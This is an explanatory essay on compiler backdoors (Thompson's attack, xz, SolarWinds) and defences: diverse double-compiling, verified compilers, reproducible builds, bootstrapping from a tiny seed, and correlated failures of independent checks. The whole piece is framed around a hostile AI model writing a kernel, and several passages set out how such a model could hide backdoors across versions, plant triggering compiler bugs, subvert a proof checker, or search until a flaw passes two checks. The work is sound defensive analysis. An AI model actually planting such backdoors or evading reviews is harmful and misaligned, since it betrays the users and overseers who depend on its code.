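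Another group at Bell Labs, where Thompson worked, took a copy of the compiler without knowing it was subverted. According to early accounts, they never noticed anything. Thompson later recalled that they did notice the compiler getting slightly bigger each time it compiled itself, which was due to a bug in the backdoor. They experimented until the backdoor stopped reproducing itself, apparently without finding out what they had removed. They noticed a problem only because the attacker had made a mistake, as with the slow logins that exposed the xz backdoor.

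Criminals have since attacked compilers in simpler ways. In 2009 a virus called Induc altered installations of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they compiled. In 2015 attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, which added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone apps. Developers could get rid of the counterfeit by installing the real Xcode, because the malicious code was not in Apple's own compiler.

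### What Thompson's moral means for an AI author

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He suggests in the lecture's subtitle that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

Nobody can follow the first piece of advice literally. Someone who wrote a whole operating system and its compiler would still need an assembler, a loader and a processor, and Thompson pointed out that each of these could contain the same kind of backdoor. The second doesn't help with an untrusted model, because people can't establish its intentions.

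The advice also concerns whoever supplies the compiler binary. In Thompson's attack, that person was the culprit, and the people who wrote `login` and the official compiler source did nothing wrong. Therefore, even knowing everything about who wrote a kernel, whether a human or a model, would not establish that the installed kernel does what its source says.

Whether a model can carry out this attack depends largely on its permissions. A model that only supplies source code can put a backdoor in that code, but it can't alter the compiler that someone else uses to build it. A coding agent that installs tools and runs builds can alter the compiler too. Thompson needed only about a hundred lines of code, so the attack is well within the ability of current models.

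Thompson also said that no amount of "source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect people from untrusted code. He is right about any check that covers only the source, including the 2009 proof of seL4, which assumed a correct compiler. His claim doesn't rule out checks that involve the binary.

### Compiling the compiler twice

In 1998 the programmer Henry Spencer suggested, in a short online post, a way to check whether a compiler's binary corresponds to its source. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed the idea into a method called diverse double-compiling (DDC), proved that it works under stated assumptions and tried it on real compilers.

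Write c(*s*, *b*) for the binary that results when compiler *b* compiles source *s*. Let *A* be the suspect compiler binary, *S* its supposed source and *T* a second compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, *A* is supposed to come from compiling *S* with an earlier copy of itself. The steps are:

1. Check that the suspect compiler can reproduce itself: c(*S*, *A*) = *A*.
2. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler: *X* = c(*S*, *T*).
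3. Compile the same source again with the result: *Y* = c(*S*, *X*).
4. Compare *Y* with *A*, bit for bit.

The first step only confirms that the tester has the right settings and library versions. A subverted compiler will pass it because it is designed to reproduce itself.

People often object that two different compilers never produce the same file. That is correct, and *X* will almost certainly differ from *A*. Wheeler illustrates the point with a short program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two compilers will turn it into two different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. A compiler is also just a program, and what it "prints" is another binary. If *X* and *A* are both faithful translations of *S*, they follow the same rules for turning source into instructions, so they must produce the same output from the same input. Therefore

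*Y* = c(*S*, *X*) = c(*S*, *A*) = *A*.

### An honest and a subverted compiler

Suppose *S* specifies that the statement "double *x*" compiles to the instruction ADD *x*, *x*. The second compiler, *T*, instead uses SHL *x*, 1, which doubles *x* by shifting its bits one place to the left. Suppose also that *S* contains one "double" statement and that both compilers translate the rest of *S* identically. Let *E* stand for Thompson's two rules.

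| Binary | If *A* is honest | If *A* is subverted |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | ADD | ADD and *E* |
| c(*S*, *A*) | ADD | ADD and *E* |
| *X* = c(*S*, *T*) | SHL | SHL |
| *Y* = c(*S*, *X*) | ADD | ADD |
| Does *Y* match *A*? | Yes | No |

*X* contains SHL because *T* made it. But *X* follows the rules written in *S*, so it compiles a "double" statement to ADD. *Y* therefore contains ADD, like the honest *A*.

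The subverted *A* passes the first check in the second row because it recognises *S* and inserts *E* again. *T* has no such rule and only translates *S*, which doesn't contain *E*. The backdoor is missing from *X* and *Y*, so the comparison reveals the backdoor in *A*.

The method fails if *T* also contains *E*. Then *X* contains SHL and *E*, *Y* contains ADD and *E*, and *Y* matches the subverted *A* exactly. If *T* has a different backdoor, the check works as usual when that backdoor doesn't affect *S*, and *Y* will normally differ from *A* when it adds something else to *S*. As Schneier points out in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), people therefore don't need to know in advance which compiler is trustworthy.

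A mismatch doesn't show which compiler is at fault, because it also occurs when *A* is honest and *T* has tampered with *S*. *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds* (Skrimstad, 2018) extended the method to more than two starting compilers, which can identify the faulty one. If two of three starting compilers lead to the same file and the third to a different one, the third is the most likely to be at fault.

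The defender has the advantage of choosing *T* after the attack. *T* can be decades old or run on another kind of processor. It can also be slow and produce slow code, because it only has to compile *S*. Someone could even write it for this purpose and keep it secret. An attacker would have had to plant matching code in every compiler the defender might choose.

Using *T* for everything and abandoning *A* would make everyone depend on *T* alone, so an attacker would need to subvert only *T*. DDC is useful because it uses each compiler to check the other.

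### What the proof assumes

Wheeler's main proof shows that if *Y* matches *A*, then *A* always behaves as *S* specifies, provided the hardware works. An automatic theorem prover produced it and a separate program checked it. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The tester has the right source, and the binary tested is the one people will use.
- *T* translates *S* correctly, including any non-standard features of the language that *S* relies on. *T* can have bugs and even backdoors, but none that affect this job.
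- The machine, the operating system and the program that compares the files don't interfere. Malicious software on the test machine could simply report a match.

A second proof shows that an honest compiler will always pass. It requires the compiler that *S* describes to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. *T* doesn't have to be deterministic. Many compilers put the current time or a folder name into their binaries, so the tester has to control such details first. If the compiler isn't deterministic, the test will probably raise a false alarm. A false match is much less of a worry, because the main proof doesn't rely on determinism.

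Some compilers come from a different parent, such as an older version. In that case the tester compiles the parent's source *S*ₚ with *T* and uses the result to compile the suspect's source:

*Y* = c(*S*, c(*S*ₚ, *T*)).

The proof then also assumes that the parent's source describes a faithful compiler.

An experiment from the 1980s seems to undermine diverse double-compiling (DDC). John Knight and Nancy Leveson had many programmers write the same program separately, and found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Two compilers may likewise share bugs. Wheeler answers that DDC is meant to detect code that recognises a compiler and copies itself into the output, and that two teams are very unlikely to write the same code of that kind by accident. This answer is convincing for accidents, but it may not hold when models wrote both compilers, because they might have written them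 with the same aim.

### Where people have used it

Wheeler's first paper on the method, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), tested tcc, a small C compiler. The test exposed a defect in how tcc handled certain 8-bit values and a problem with some of its floating-point constants. Neither was a backdoor, but they show that a compiler can fail the comparison if it mistranslates itself even slightly.

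For the dissertation, Wheeler added tests of two small Lisp compilers, one honest and one with a self-reproducing backdoor, and DDC detected the backdoor. The largest test was on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. Many attempts failed for mundane reasons, such as the name of an output folder, an outdated command format and a support library, but the files eventually matched.

Skrimstad put a self-reproducing backdoor into the Go compiler and detected it with three starting compilers. In 2022 Nathanaëlle Courant, Julien Lepiller and Gabriel Scherer applied DDC to the compiler for OCaml, the language in which several proof assistants are written, and found no such attack in the version they tested. A 2023 master's thesis by Niklas Rosencrantz used DDC against a simulated theft of bitcoin.

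*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives most attention to GNU Mes, a small C compiler that some projects use to start building a whole operating system from source. Its developers rebuilt it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got an identical file each time. Wheeler welcomes this result but warns that it adds limited confidence, because the three GCC versions have a common history and the distributions share many components. If someone had subverted GCC before the oldest of the three versions was released, all three could contain the same backdoor.

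The page also lists related work as recent as January 2026, when Laurent Huberdeau presented a set of C tools that people can build from an ordinary Unix command shell. The list is still short for a method that has been public for two decades, probably in part because attackers have easier options. Cox observes on research!rsc that hardly anyone checks that the binaries they install match the published source, so an attacker rarely needs anything as elaborate as Thompson's backdoor.

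### What a match does not show

A match means that the binary corresponds to the source. If the source contains a backdoor, the binary will contain it too, and DDC will report a match. In the example, DDC would not catch an attacker who left *E* in *S*, because *T* would translate *E* along with everything else, and *X* and *Y* would both contain it.

In a mild example from 2016, programmers discovered that Microsoft's C++ compiler was quietly inserting calls to a monitoring function into the programs it compiled. Wheeler notes that DDC would not normally detect this, because the behaviour was presumably in the compiler's source.

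This limits DDC's usefulness against an AI author. For GCC, a match is very reassuring because many people have read and changed its source over several decades. Anthropic's model-written C compiler has about 100,000 lines, and one careful reading at the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier would take about 62 working days.

That compiler is also written in Rust, so anyone can build it with a Rust compiler they already have. Whether the resulting binary matches the source then depends on the Rust compiler, which the model did not write. The simplest defence against a model that tampers with binaries is to accept only source code from it and build everything on machines it can't reach.

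The situation is more difficult if the compiler can compile itself and the model maintains it over several versions. The model could put *E* in the source of version 1, where a busy reviewer might overlook it, and remove it from the source of version 2. The binary of version 2 would still contain the backdoor, because version 1 produced it. Suppose that somebody now applies DDC in its general form, with version 1 as the parent:

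*Y* = c(*S*₂, c(*S*₁, *T*)).

*S*₁ contains the backdoor, so the first compilation recreates it, the second passes it on, and the result matches the subverted binary. Someone who had read only *S*₂ would wrongly conclude that version 2 was clean. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only if the parent is faithful. Wheeler therefore recommends reviewing both sources. Another solution is to require that each release reproduce itself when it compiles its own source, and to run the simple form of DDC on it. *S*₂ is then the only source involved, and *E* would cause a mismatch.

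A model could also use a compiler bug instead of a hidden rule. In 2015 Scott Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr showed how an innocent-looking change to `sudo`, a program that gives users administrator privileges, could become a backdoor when compiled by a compiler with a particular bug. The changed source was correct C, and the compiler bug was accidental. A model that wrote both a compiler and a kernel could plant a small error in the compiler and a harmless-looking line in the kernel that triggers it. A reviewer who found either one would probably take it for an accident. DDC would miss the error because it is in the compiler's source.

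### Proving the compiler correct

A proof about the compiler can deal with both the hidden rule and the planted bug. CompCert, the C compiler that held up well in the random tests of 2011, has a theorem that can be written roughly as follows. For every program *p* that obeys the rules of C,

if CompCert translates *p* into *q*, then everything *q* can do is something *p* allows.

Compiler correctness is refinement again, with the source program as the specification. The proof must cover every program, including `login`. If a hostile author added Thompson's first rule to the compiler, the proof would have to show that the compiled `login`, which accepts a secret password, does only what its source allows. That is false, so a sound checker would reject the proof. A model could therefore in principle write a new compiler together with a proof of its correctness.

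The compiler's users would still have to read the theorem, which depends on formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions. Both definitions are long, but they describe public standards that many experts know, so they are easier to check than the specification of a new program.

A hostile author could exploit the theorem's limits. It doesn't cover programs that break the rules of C, for example by reading past the end of an array, so each program needs its own proof that it never breaks them. seL4 has such a proof. Refinement also doesn't preserve secrecy, so a compiler could satisfy a theorem of this kind and still leak a key through padding bytes.

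CompCert also produces assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, and relies on an ordinary assembler and linker to produce the finished binary. Karger and Schell had already noted that an assembler can carry the same backdoor as a compiler.

Even CompCert is vulnerable to Thompson's attack. Its developers wrote most of it in Rocq's own language and proved that version correct. Rocq then translates it into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler produces the binary that runs. A subverted OCaml compiler could recognise CompCert and add a rule about `login` to the binary. The proof would remain valid because it doesn't cover that binary. The DDC test of OCaml in 2022 is some evidence that this hasn't happened. CakeML doesn't have this gap because its proof covers the compiler's own binary.

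Wheeler suggests combining the two methods by using a proved compiler as *T*, even if it lacks the optimisations that people want for everyday use. A match would then show that the binary of a faster, unproved compiler corresponds to its source, with much less doubt about *T*.

### Proving the binary instead

The proof of xv6 and the binary check for seL4 avoid the problem, because both are about the kernel's binary, whichever compiler produced it.

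| Method | What it establishes | Does it catch a backdoor in the compiler's source? | What people still rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDC | The compiler's binary matches its source | No | The second compiler, the test machine, readers of the source |
| Verified compiler | Each program it compiles does only what its source allows | Yes, in the proved part | The definitions of C and the processor, the proof checker, the tools that built the compiler |
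| Proof about a binary | One program meets its specification | Yes, if it affects that program in a way the specification forbids | The specification, the machine model, the proof checker |

The methods suit different parts of a TCB. A proof about the binary gives the strongest result but covers only one version of one program. A verified compiler needs one large proof and then protects everything people build with it, as long as the source is correct. DDC takes by far the least work. It needs no specification, and almost any project with a deterministic compiler could use it.

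For a kernel from an untrusted model, a proof about the binary seems the best choice, because what the theorem covers holds even if both the model and the compiler are malicious. But a compiler also produced the proof checker. Rocq, which checked the xv6 proof, is an OCaml program. A subverted OCaml compiler could recognise Rocq's checker and add a rule to accept any proof that contains a secret marker. Neither the checker's source nor the list of axioms would reveal the change, and a model that included the marker in its proof could "prove" that any kernel was secure. The best available defences are to apply DDC to the compiler that built the checker, and to recheck the proof with a checker built by an unrelated compiler.

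## What do reproducible builds and bootstrapping from a small seed add?

Most people download a kernel or proof checker as a binary that somebody else built. An attacker who controls the build machine can alter that binary even if the source and the compiler contain nothing malicious. In 2020, intruders in the network of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, replaced one of its source files whenever the build system compiled the product. The source in the company's repository looked clean, but about 18,000 customers downloaded the altered product, which carried the company's genuine signature.

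Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, gives this attack as a reason to want reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source, build environment and instructions gets the same binary, bit for bit. Outsiders can then repeat the build and compare the results. (SolarWinds kept its source private, so outsiders could not have done this, but the company could have.)

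### Why two builds of the same source differ

Most software needs some work before it builds identically every time. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a set of slides on rebuilding the Linux distribution Debian, lists timestamps as the main cause of differences, followed by build paths and then everything else. For example, the Linux kernel's build by default puts the current time, the user's name and the machine's name into the binary. If the kernel has to check signatures on its add-on modules, the build may also create a new random signing key each time.

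*Kettle*, a 2026 paper on proving where software came from, describes some less obvious causes. Programs that pack files into an archive may store them in whatever order the disk returns them, and parallel jobs may finish in a different order on each run.

Developers remove these differences one at a time. They use the SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH setting to give the build tools a fixed date, usually that of the last change to the source. They build in a folder with a fixed name or have the compiler leave the path out. They also sort files before packing them and create signing keys in advance. Sometimes they have to replace a tool. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, reports that the sound files in the GNOME Clocks program got a new serial number in every build until a developer switched to a different audio encoder.

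The project also maintains a file system, disorderfs, that shuffles the order of files so that developers notice when a build depends on that order. Parallelism is harder to control, because the operating system determines when each thread runs. *Nix wrote half of my debugger* (Zakaria, 2026) describes a virtual machine that fixes even the order in which threads run.

### What a match proves

Suppose a distribution publishes a kernel binary and an outside rebuilder compiles the same source. If the two binaries are identical, and the rebuilder is honest and used uncompromised tools, then nobody altered the binary between the source and the user. If a user requires ten rebuilders to agree with the distribution, only one of them has to be honest, and the user doesn't have to know which. A dishonest rebuilder can report a false mismatch, but the only harm is that someone has to investigate it.

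The argument fails if all the rebuilders use the same subverted tool. A rebuilder can't switch to another compiler, as a DDC tester can, because that would produce a different file. All ten therefore have to use the same version, and they will probably download it from the same distribution. If that compiler contains Thompson's backdoor, all ten will build the same subverted kernel and report a match.

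In a newer approach, Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus have run a compiler inside a system that also produces a cryptographic proof that the claimed compiler translated the claimed source. Users can check the proof instead of repeating the build, but it would be just as valid if the compiler had a backdoor.

### How much software people have actually rebuilt

Published reproducibility rates measure different things. Debian's older test system builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions to find out whether the package can build identically. A newer service, reproduce.debian.net, uses a record of the original build environment to try to recreate the binaries that Debian distributes, so only this second kind of test could expose an altered download.

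| Software | What the testers did | Identical |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release | Built each package twice under different conditions | 95.4% |
| Debian's next release | Rebuilt the published binaries | 97.2% |
| Security updates for Debian's current release | Rebuilt the published binaries | 82.7% |
| Android apps from F-Droid | Rebuilt versions that had matched when published | 78% |
| Popular Python packages from PyPI | Rebuilt the published packages with two different tools | 15.4% and 19.1% |
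| Docker images | Built them from public recipes | 2.7% |

The Debian figures are for 64-bit x86 machines in spring 2026. The first comes from the Reproducible Builds test pages and the other two from Levsen. The rate for security updates is based on few packages, with only 15 failures, but people install these updates in a hurry. The rest of the table comes from studies that Reproducible Builds summarised in its February and July reports. The Docker figure excludes the many images that could not be built at all.

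Software that was once rebuilt successfully may not be rebuildable later. Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions from F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, all of which had matched in an earlier rebuild. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those matched. Most of the failures occurred because a component the build needed had disappeared. A team that wants others to be able to check its kernel in ten years therefore has to archive the build tools as well as the source.

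For Python, Jens Dietrich and colleagues wrote a tool that ignores differences it classes as harmless. It accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. Such a tool is useful for ordinary packages, but an attacker can study its rules about what is harmless, so for a kernel it is better to require bit-for-bit identical rebuilds.

NixOS is a distribution whose packages come with exact descriptions of their build environments. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt more than 700,000 packages from versions of its collection between 2017 and 2023. The share that were identical to the originals ranged from 69% to 91% and rose over time. More recent work puts it above 90%. *Nix* (2026) notes that the 2025 study downloaded the tools for each build from the NixOS server instead of building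 them. *Nix* argues that building everything would hardly have changed the rate, which is plausible. But if a compiler on that server had been subverted, every rebuild would have used it and the results would still have matched.

### Rules and rebuilders

Reproducibility was a goal for Debian until May 2026, when its *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if nobody can reproduce it, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. That release is due in mid-2027, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. The release team grants exceptions on request, and older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

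In Levsen's demonstration, a tool that checks an installed system found that 60 of 2,268 packages did not reproduce. An attacker who wants to alter a binary would have good reason to choose one of these, because nobody would be surprised by the mismatch.

F-Droid is stricter about apps whose developers promise reproducibility. It does not publish them if they fail the check, as *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) explains. Guix, a distribution similar to NixOS, leaves the check to its users, who can run a command that compares their own builds with the binaries on Guix's servers.

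Few people independently rebuild packages so far. Levsen counts five or six installations of the rebuilding software for Debian, about five for Arch and one for Fedora, and asks the audience to set up more: "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducibility does not make users more secure by itself. Somebody has to rebuild the software, and the program that installs it has to warn users about mismatches or refuse to continue.

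### What rebuilding could have done about xz

The xz backdoor, which Freund noticed because it slowed down logins, was added during the build, so nobody had to tamper with a binary. The project's source was in a public GitHub repository, but many distributions built xz from a release archive that Jia Tan had prepared. A file of build instructions in that archive had lines that were not in the repository. During the build, those lines unpacked a script and machine code from the fake test files and inserted the machine code into liblzma, a library that the login program sshd loads on some systems.

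A rebuilder who repeated Debian's build would have started from the same archive and got the same backdoored library. The matching binaries would have correctly shown that the library came from the archive, but nobody had checked whether the archive came from the repository.

Comparing the files in the release archive directly with the GitHub source raises too many false alarms, because legitimate archives also contain extra files, such as manual pages and generated configuration scripts. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) suggests comparing the built libraries instead. The distribution would build xz once from the release archive and once from the GitHub source. If the extra files are harmless, both builds should produce the same library.

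Malka tried this on NixOS. The libraries were identical for a clean version of xz, as expected, but they were also identical for the backdoored version, because the attacker's script checked for signs of a build for the targeted distributions, such as Debian and Fedora, and did nothing on NixOS. After Malka set the variable the script checked for, the libraries differed. The one from the release archive was 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained an extra function that analysts had already linked to the backdoor.

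So on NixOS the check would not have caught the attack as it happened, and Malka concedes that the post's title is "a little bit catchy". The check would probably have worked on a distribution that the attack targeted. It would still have failed if Jia Tan had put the extra lines in the repository, because both builds would then have included them. But an attacker who has to put them there runs a greater risk that reviewers will read them.

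PostgreSQL, the database Freund works on, has made its release archives reproducible, so anyone can confirm that an archive came from the repository. For projects that haven't done this, a tool called VCAligner matches the contents of a release to the exact revision it came from. In a test on 2,984 Python packages, version labels in the repositories seemed to identify the right revision for 85% of them. For the other 15%, auditors would have had to examine more than 10 million changes. VCAligner reduced the total to under 65,000.

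When a model writes a kernel from scratch, the team can easily close the gap by building from the exact revision that its reviewers read, regenerating every generated file, and rejecting any release archive that the model's agent packed.

### From a few hundred bytes to GCC

Rebuilders still need a first compiler. Guix used to start from about 250 megabytes of ready-made binaries, including GCC and a command shell, which nobody could realistically inspect. A bootstrappable build starts from a bootstrap seed, a binary small enough for a person to read, and builds everything else from source. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced in 2023 that the builds of more than 22,000 packages now started from a seed of 357 bytes.

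The seed is a program called hex0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file, skips the comments, and writes out the corresponding bytes. Its own source is its binary written in hexadecimal, with a comment explaining each instruction. Someone with a processor manual can check all 357 bytes by hand.

Programmers then use hex0 to build slightly more convenient languages. Here is one small step, comparing two numbers and jumping elsewhere if they are equal, in three of them:

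```
hex0:   39D3          74 14
hex2:   39D3          74 !loop_options_done
M0:     cmp_ebx,edx   je %loop_options_done
```

In hex0, the programmer has to count the distance of the jump, which is 20 bytes, or 14 in hexadecimal. The hex2 tool calculates the distance if the programmer names the destination. M0 is a simple assembly language, in which instructions also have names.

The project live-bootstrap carries this chain all the way to a modern Linux system. Its document *parts.rst* describes the main stages after M0:

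1. A compiler for a small part of C, written in M0. It builds M2-Planet, a compiler for a larger part of C.
2. Mes, an interpreter for the language Scheme, which M2-Planet can compile. Mes runs a better C compiler that is written in Scheme.
3. tcc, the small C compiler that Wheeler used to test DDC. The project recompiles one version three times to add features that the Scheme compiler couldn't handle.
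4. GCC 4.0.4, which tcc can build, and then GCC 4.7.4, the last version written in C. It can also compile C++, the language of later versions.
5. GCC 10.4, the last version that 4.7 can build, which is new enough to build GCC 13.

Along the way, live-bootstrap builds seven versions of Perl and eight of Python. It needs so many because the source of a program like Perl often includes files that an earlier copy of Perl generated. The project doesn't use generated parsers or configuration scripts, because people can't realistically audit them, so it has to go back to versions old enough not to need them.

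Every compiler in this chain is built from source that people can read, using tools that were also built from such source, so Thompson's backdoor would have to be in one of those sources or in the seed. Guix's developers call the attack "only a symptom of an incomplete or missing bootstrap story".

People still have to read the sources, though, and GCC has millions of lines. Even the small early compilers have flaws. FransFaase, who had been studying the M2 compilers, called them "kind of buggy" in *Two compilers before MES* (2024), a comment on a 2024 article about live-bootstrap.

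### What the seed rests on

| Project | Binary seed | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| stage0 | 256 bytes, later 181 | A running kernel |
| live-bootstrap | 357 bytes for hex0 and 737 for a simple shell in 2021, both smaller now | Firmware, and another computer to prepare the disk |
| Guix | 357 bytes | A 25-megabyte program that directs the first builds, and a running Linux kernel |

stage0 is the part of the chain from hex0 to M2-Planet, which both of the other projects use. The 256-byte figure comes from the project's own page, *stage0-posix*, and the early live-bootstrap sizes from a message that Courtès (2021), in *wip-full-source-bootstrap*, quotes. The sizes are for 32-bit x86 processors.

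The kernel that runs the build could undermine all this, because it could change a compiler's binary in memory or return altered source when a program reads a file, so live-bootstrap now builds kernels too. A tiny boot program compiles a small kernel written in hex0, and that kernel runs the early compilers. Those compilers build Fiwix, a simple imitation of 1990s Linux, and Fiwix runs the build until it produces Linux 4.14.

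The first of those kernels still relies on the machine's firmware, as a developer mentions in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2022). *Practicalities* (anton, 2024) suggests using coreboot, an open-source replacement. But coreboot runs only on some machines, and somebody has to build it with trustworthy tools too.

Someone also has to put the seed and all the source files on a disk, which takes another working computer. live-bootstrap's developers call this an unsolved problem. A team could prepare the disk on two unrelated machines and compare the contents, but the comparison could miss tampering if both machines had the same malicious software.

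### A model's kernel on tools older than the model

The age of these tools helps a team whose kernel comes from an untrusted model. GCC 4.7.4 came out in 2014 and GCC 10.4 in 2022, before any model could have written a kernel or a compiler. If the team takes the sources from archives of that time and compares their hashes with ones published then, it can be sure that the model did not write or alter them. The team should also use a revision of live-bootstrap from before the model existed, because people are still changing its build scripts.

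The team would then build the tools from the seed, out of the model's reach, and use them to compile the source code the model wrote. Other organisations could repeat the whole process and compare their final binaries. This rules out a coding agent quietly altering the compiler, or an intruder altering the kernel on the build server.

A kernel in Rust, such as Ginux, takes longer to build from a small seed. Each version of the Rust compiler normally needs the previous version to build it. Guix starts with a separate Rust compiler written in C++, which can build an old version of the official one, but dozens of later versions must then be built in turn to reach the current one. Asking the model for a kernel in C would avoid these steps but lose Rust's protection against memory errors.

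Reproducible builds and bootstrapping give no evidence about the kernel's source. If the model left the secret number in the permission check, everyone who rebuilt the kernel would get the same backdoored binary. But the flaw would at least have to be in the source, where reviewers can read it and a proof can cover it.

If the kernel has a proof about its binary, like the Rocq proof that Kaashoek and Zeldovich published for xv6 in 2026, the compiler is already outside the TCB, and the seed is more useful for building the proof checker. In 2022, researchers applied DDC to OCaml by building its compiler by way of a small one written in Scheme. The small compiler ran on Guile, a Scheme system that live-bootstrap can build from its seed. A team could extend this route to the version of OCaml that Rocq needs, then recheck the kernel's proof with a copy of Rocq that no model had helped to build.

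## When do two checks count as independent if models wrote both?

Rechecking a kernel's proof with a second copy of Rocq helps only if the two copies wouldn't both accept the same false proof. Every other double check depends on a similar condition. DDC needs a second compiler that lacks the first one's backdoor. Ten rebuilders give little protection if they all download the same subverted compiler, and a second code reviewer is useless if it overlooks whatever the first one overlooked. If models wrote or carried out both checks, there are new reasons to doubt that the checks will fail differently.

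### The chance of missing the same flaw

Suppose each of two checks misses a flaw with probability *p*. If the misses are independent, both checks miss it with probability *p*². If they aren't, that probability also depends on the correlation *r*, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 when the checks always miss the same flaws.

Let *M*₁ be 1 if the first check misses the flaw and 0 if it catches it, and define *M*₂ in the same way for the second check. The chance that both miss is the average of *M*₁*M*₂, which equals the product of the two separate averages plus their covariance:

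P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 1% and *r* = 0.3, the chance that both checks miss a flaw is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099 = 0.00307, or about 0.31%. Independent checks would both miss only 0.01% of flaws, so the correlation makes a joint miss about 31 times as likely. The second check misses about 31% of the flaws that got past the first, so adding it reduces missed flaws by a factor of a little more than three, compared with a hundred if the checks were independent.

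*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general formula for how often two checks of unequal quality miss the same flaw, and the upper and lower limits on that rate. If one check misses 10% of flaws and the other misses 5%, independent checks would both miss 0.5%, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 5%.

With three or more checks, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the checks miss the same flaw. Suppose that three checks each miss half of all flaws, and that any two of them both miss a quarter, just as independent checks would. All three might miss the same quarter, or there might be no flaw that all three miss. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%, while the correlations between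 pairs of models predicted about 2.3%.

### An author who can aim at both

These formulas treat flaws as random, which is reasonable for accidental flaws but not for those a hostile author plants. If the author can run copies of both checks in private, it can keep writing candidates until one passes both, and submit only that one.

If each candidate has a 0.31% chance of passing both checks, 1,000 varied attempts give about a 95% chance that at least one passes. If the checks were fully independent, the author would need about 30,000 attempts for the same chance, which is still not many for a model. Independence therefore makes the search longer but may not stop it from succeeding. The false Collatz disproof, for example, got past two separately written Lean checkers.

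The calculation is different if the author can't test its code against one of the checks. It can still make sure that the flaw passes the check it knows. If that flaw is typical of those that the known check misses, the hidden check will miss it about 31% of the time when *r* is 0.3, but only 1% of the time when the checks are independent. So independence helps most when the team keeps one check secret, or chooses it after the code has arrived, as a DDC tester can do with the second compiler.

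### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers met this problem long before language models, in N-version programming. Separate teams write several programs from one specification, and a system runs them all and takes the majority answer. The idea was in use by the 1980s, for example in the Airbus A310, which had two different programs controlling its slats and flaps. Calculations of its benefit usually assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

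Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

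Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on each of two of those inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives about 127 as the number of inputs with multiple failures expected if the programs had failed independently.

Some of the shared mistakes were simple. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and one way to do this is to measure the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Students at different universities also made some of the same mistakes, and the student with the most experience of real-time programming had several in common with others.

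Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults and cited their own experiments, in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a better rate than any the UCLA group had published. They added that the UCLA papers had never tested for independence. Counting identical faults doesn't test it, because two programs can have different faults and still fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA project in which 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, failed the same test of independence in an analysis that one of the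 critics had worked on.

The reply is convincing, partly because the original claim was narrow. Knight and Leveson had rejected independence for one small program, without claiming that N-version programming was useless. In their data, voting groups of three programs failed roughly 17 times less often than single programs.

### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

The programmers didn't have to copy from each other, or even think alike, for their failures to coincide. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let *θ* be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. If two people write their programs with no contact at all, the chance that both fail on an input picked at random is the average of *θ*²:

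P(both fail) = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program has an even chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.25% of inputs, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. The same formula applies to two reviewers, with flaws in place of inputs, because a subtle flaw is hard for everybody to see.

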